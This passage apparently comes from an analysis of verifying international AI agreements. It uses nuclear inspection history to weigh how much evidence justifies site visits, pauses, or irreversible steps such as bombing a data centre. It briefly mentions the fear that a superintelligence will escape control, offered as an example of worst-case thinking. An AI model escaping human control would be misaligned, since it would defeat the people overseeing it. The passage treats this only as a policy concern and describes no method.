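Panda and McKeon warn verifiers against worst-case thinking. The more damage a technology could do, they write, the harder it is for governments to ignore the worst possibilities. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never left American planning. The corresponding fears in AI are that a superintelligence will escape control and that a rival will cross a dangerous threshold first. In Iraq's case, such thinking led American analysts to concentrate on the small part of the nuclear programme that they could not account for, and to give too little weight to the large part that inspectors had dismantled.

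People who expect AI to become dangerous within a few years can reply that waiting for more evidence suited slower technologies. Governments had months or years to investigate Iraq's centrifuges and North Korea's tunnels, whereas a large enough cluster could finish a forbidden training run in weeks. Daley, who does not argue for haste in general, agrees that a system gives no warning if it detects a run only after the model has been trained and copied, though it still provides information.

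How sure a government needs to be that another country is cheating depends on the action it is considering. It should act when the probability of cheating, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, exceeds the probability of innocence multiplied by the harm of acting wrongly. If ignoring a real violation would be 99 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, any probability of cheating above 1 percent justifies a visit. On these figures, inspectors should visit all of the roughly 51 sites flagged in the earlier example without waiting for a second test. Visiting them all at once, with teams as large as the one at Kumchang-ri, would take about 700 people.

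Bombing a data centre or leaving the agreement requires stronger evidence than a visit or a pause, because a mistake could start a war or the race the parties had signed to prevent. Acting wrongly would then do about as much harm as ignoring a violation, so the government should at least think a violation more likely than not before it acts. A short timetable is a good argument for fast visits and pauses, which the parties can reverse, but a much weaker one for irreversible steps. A government that imagines only the worst case will still find almost any suspicion sufficient for those steps.
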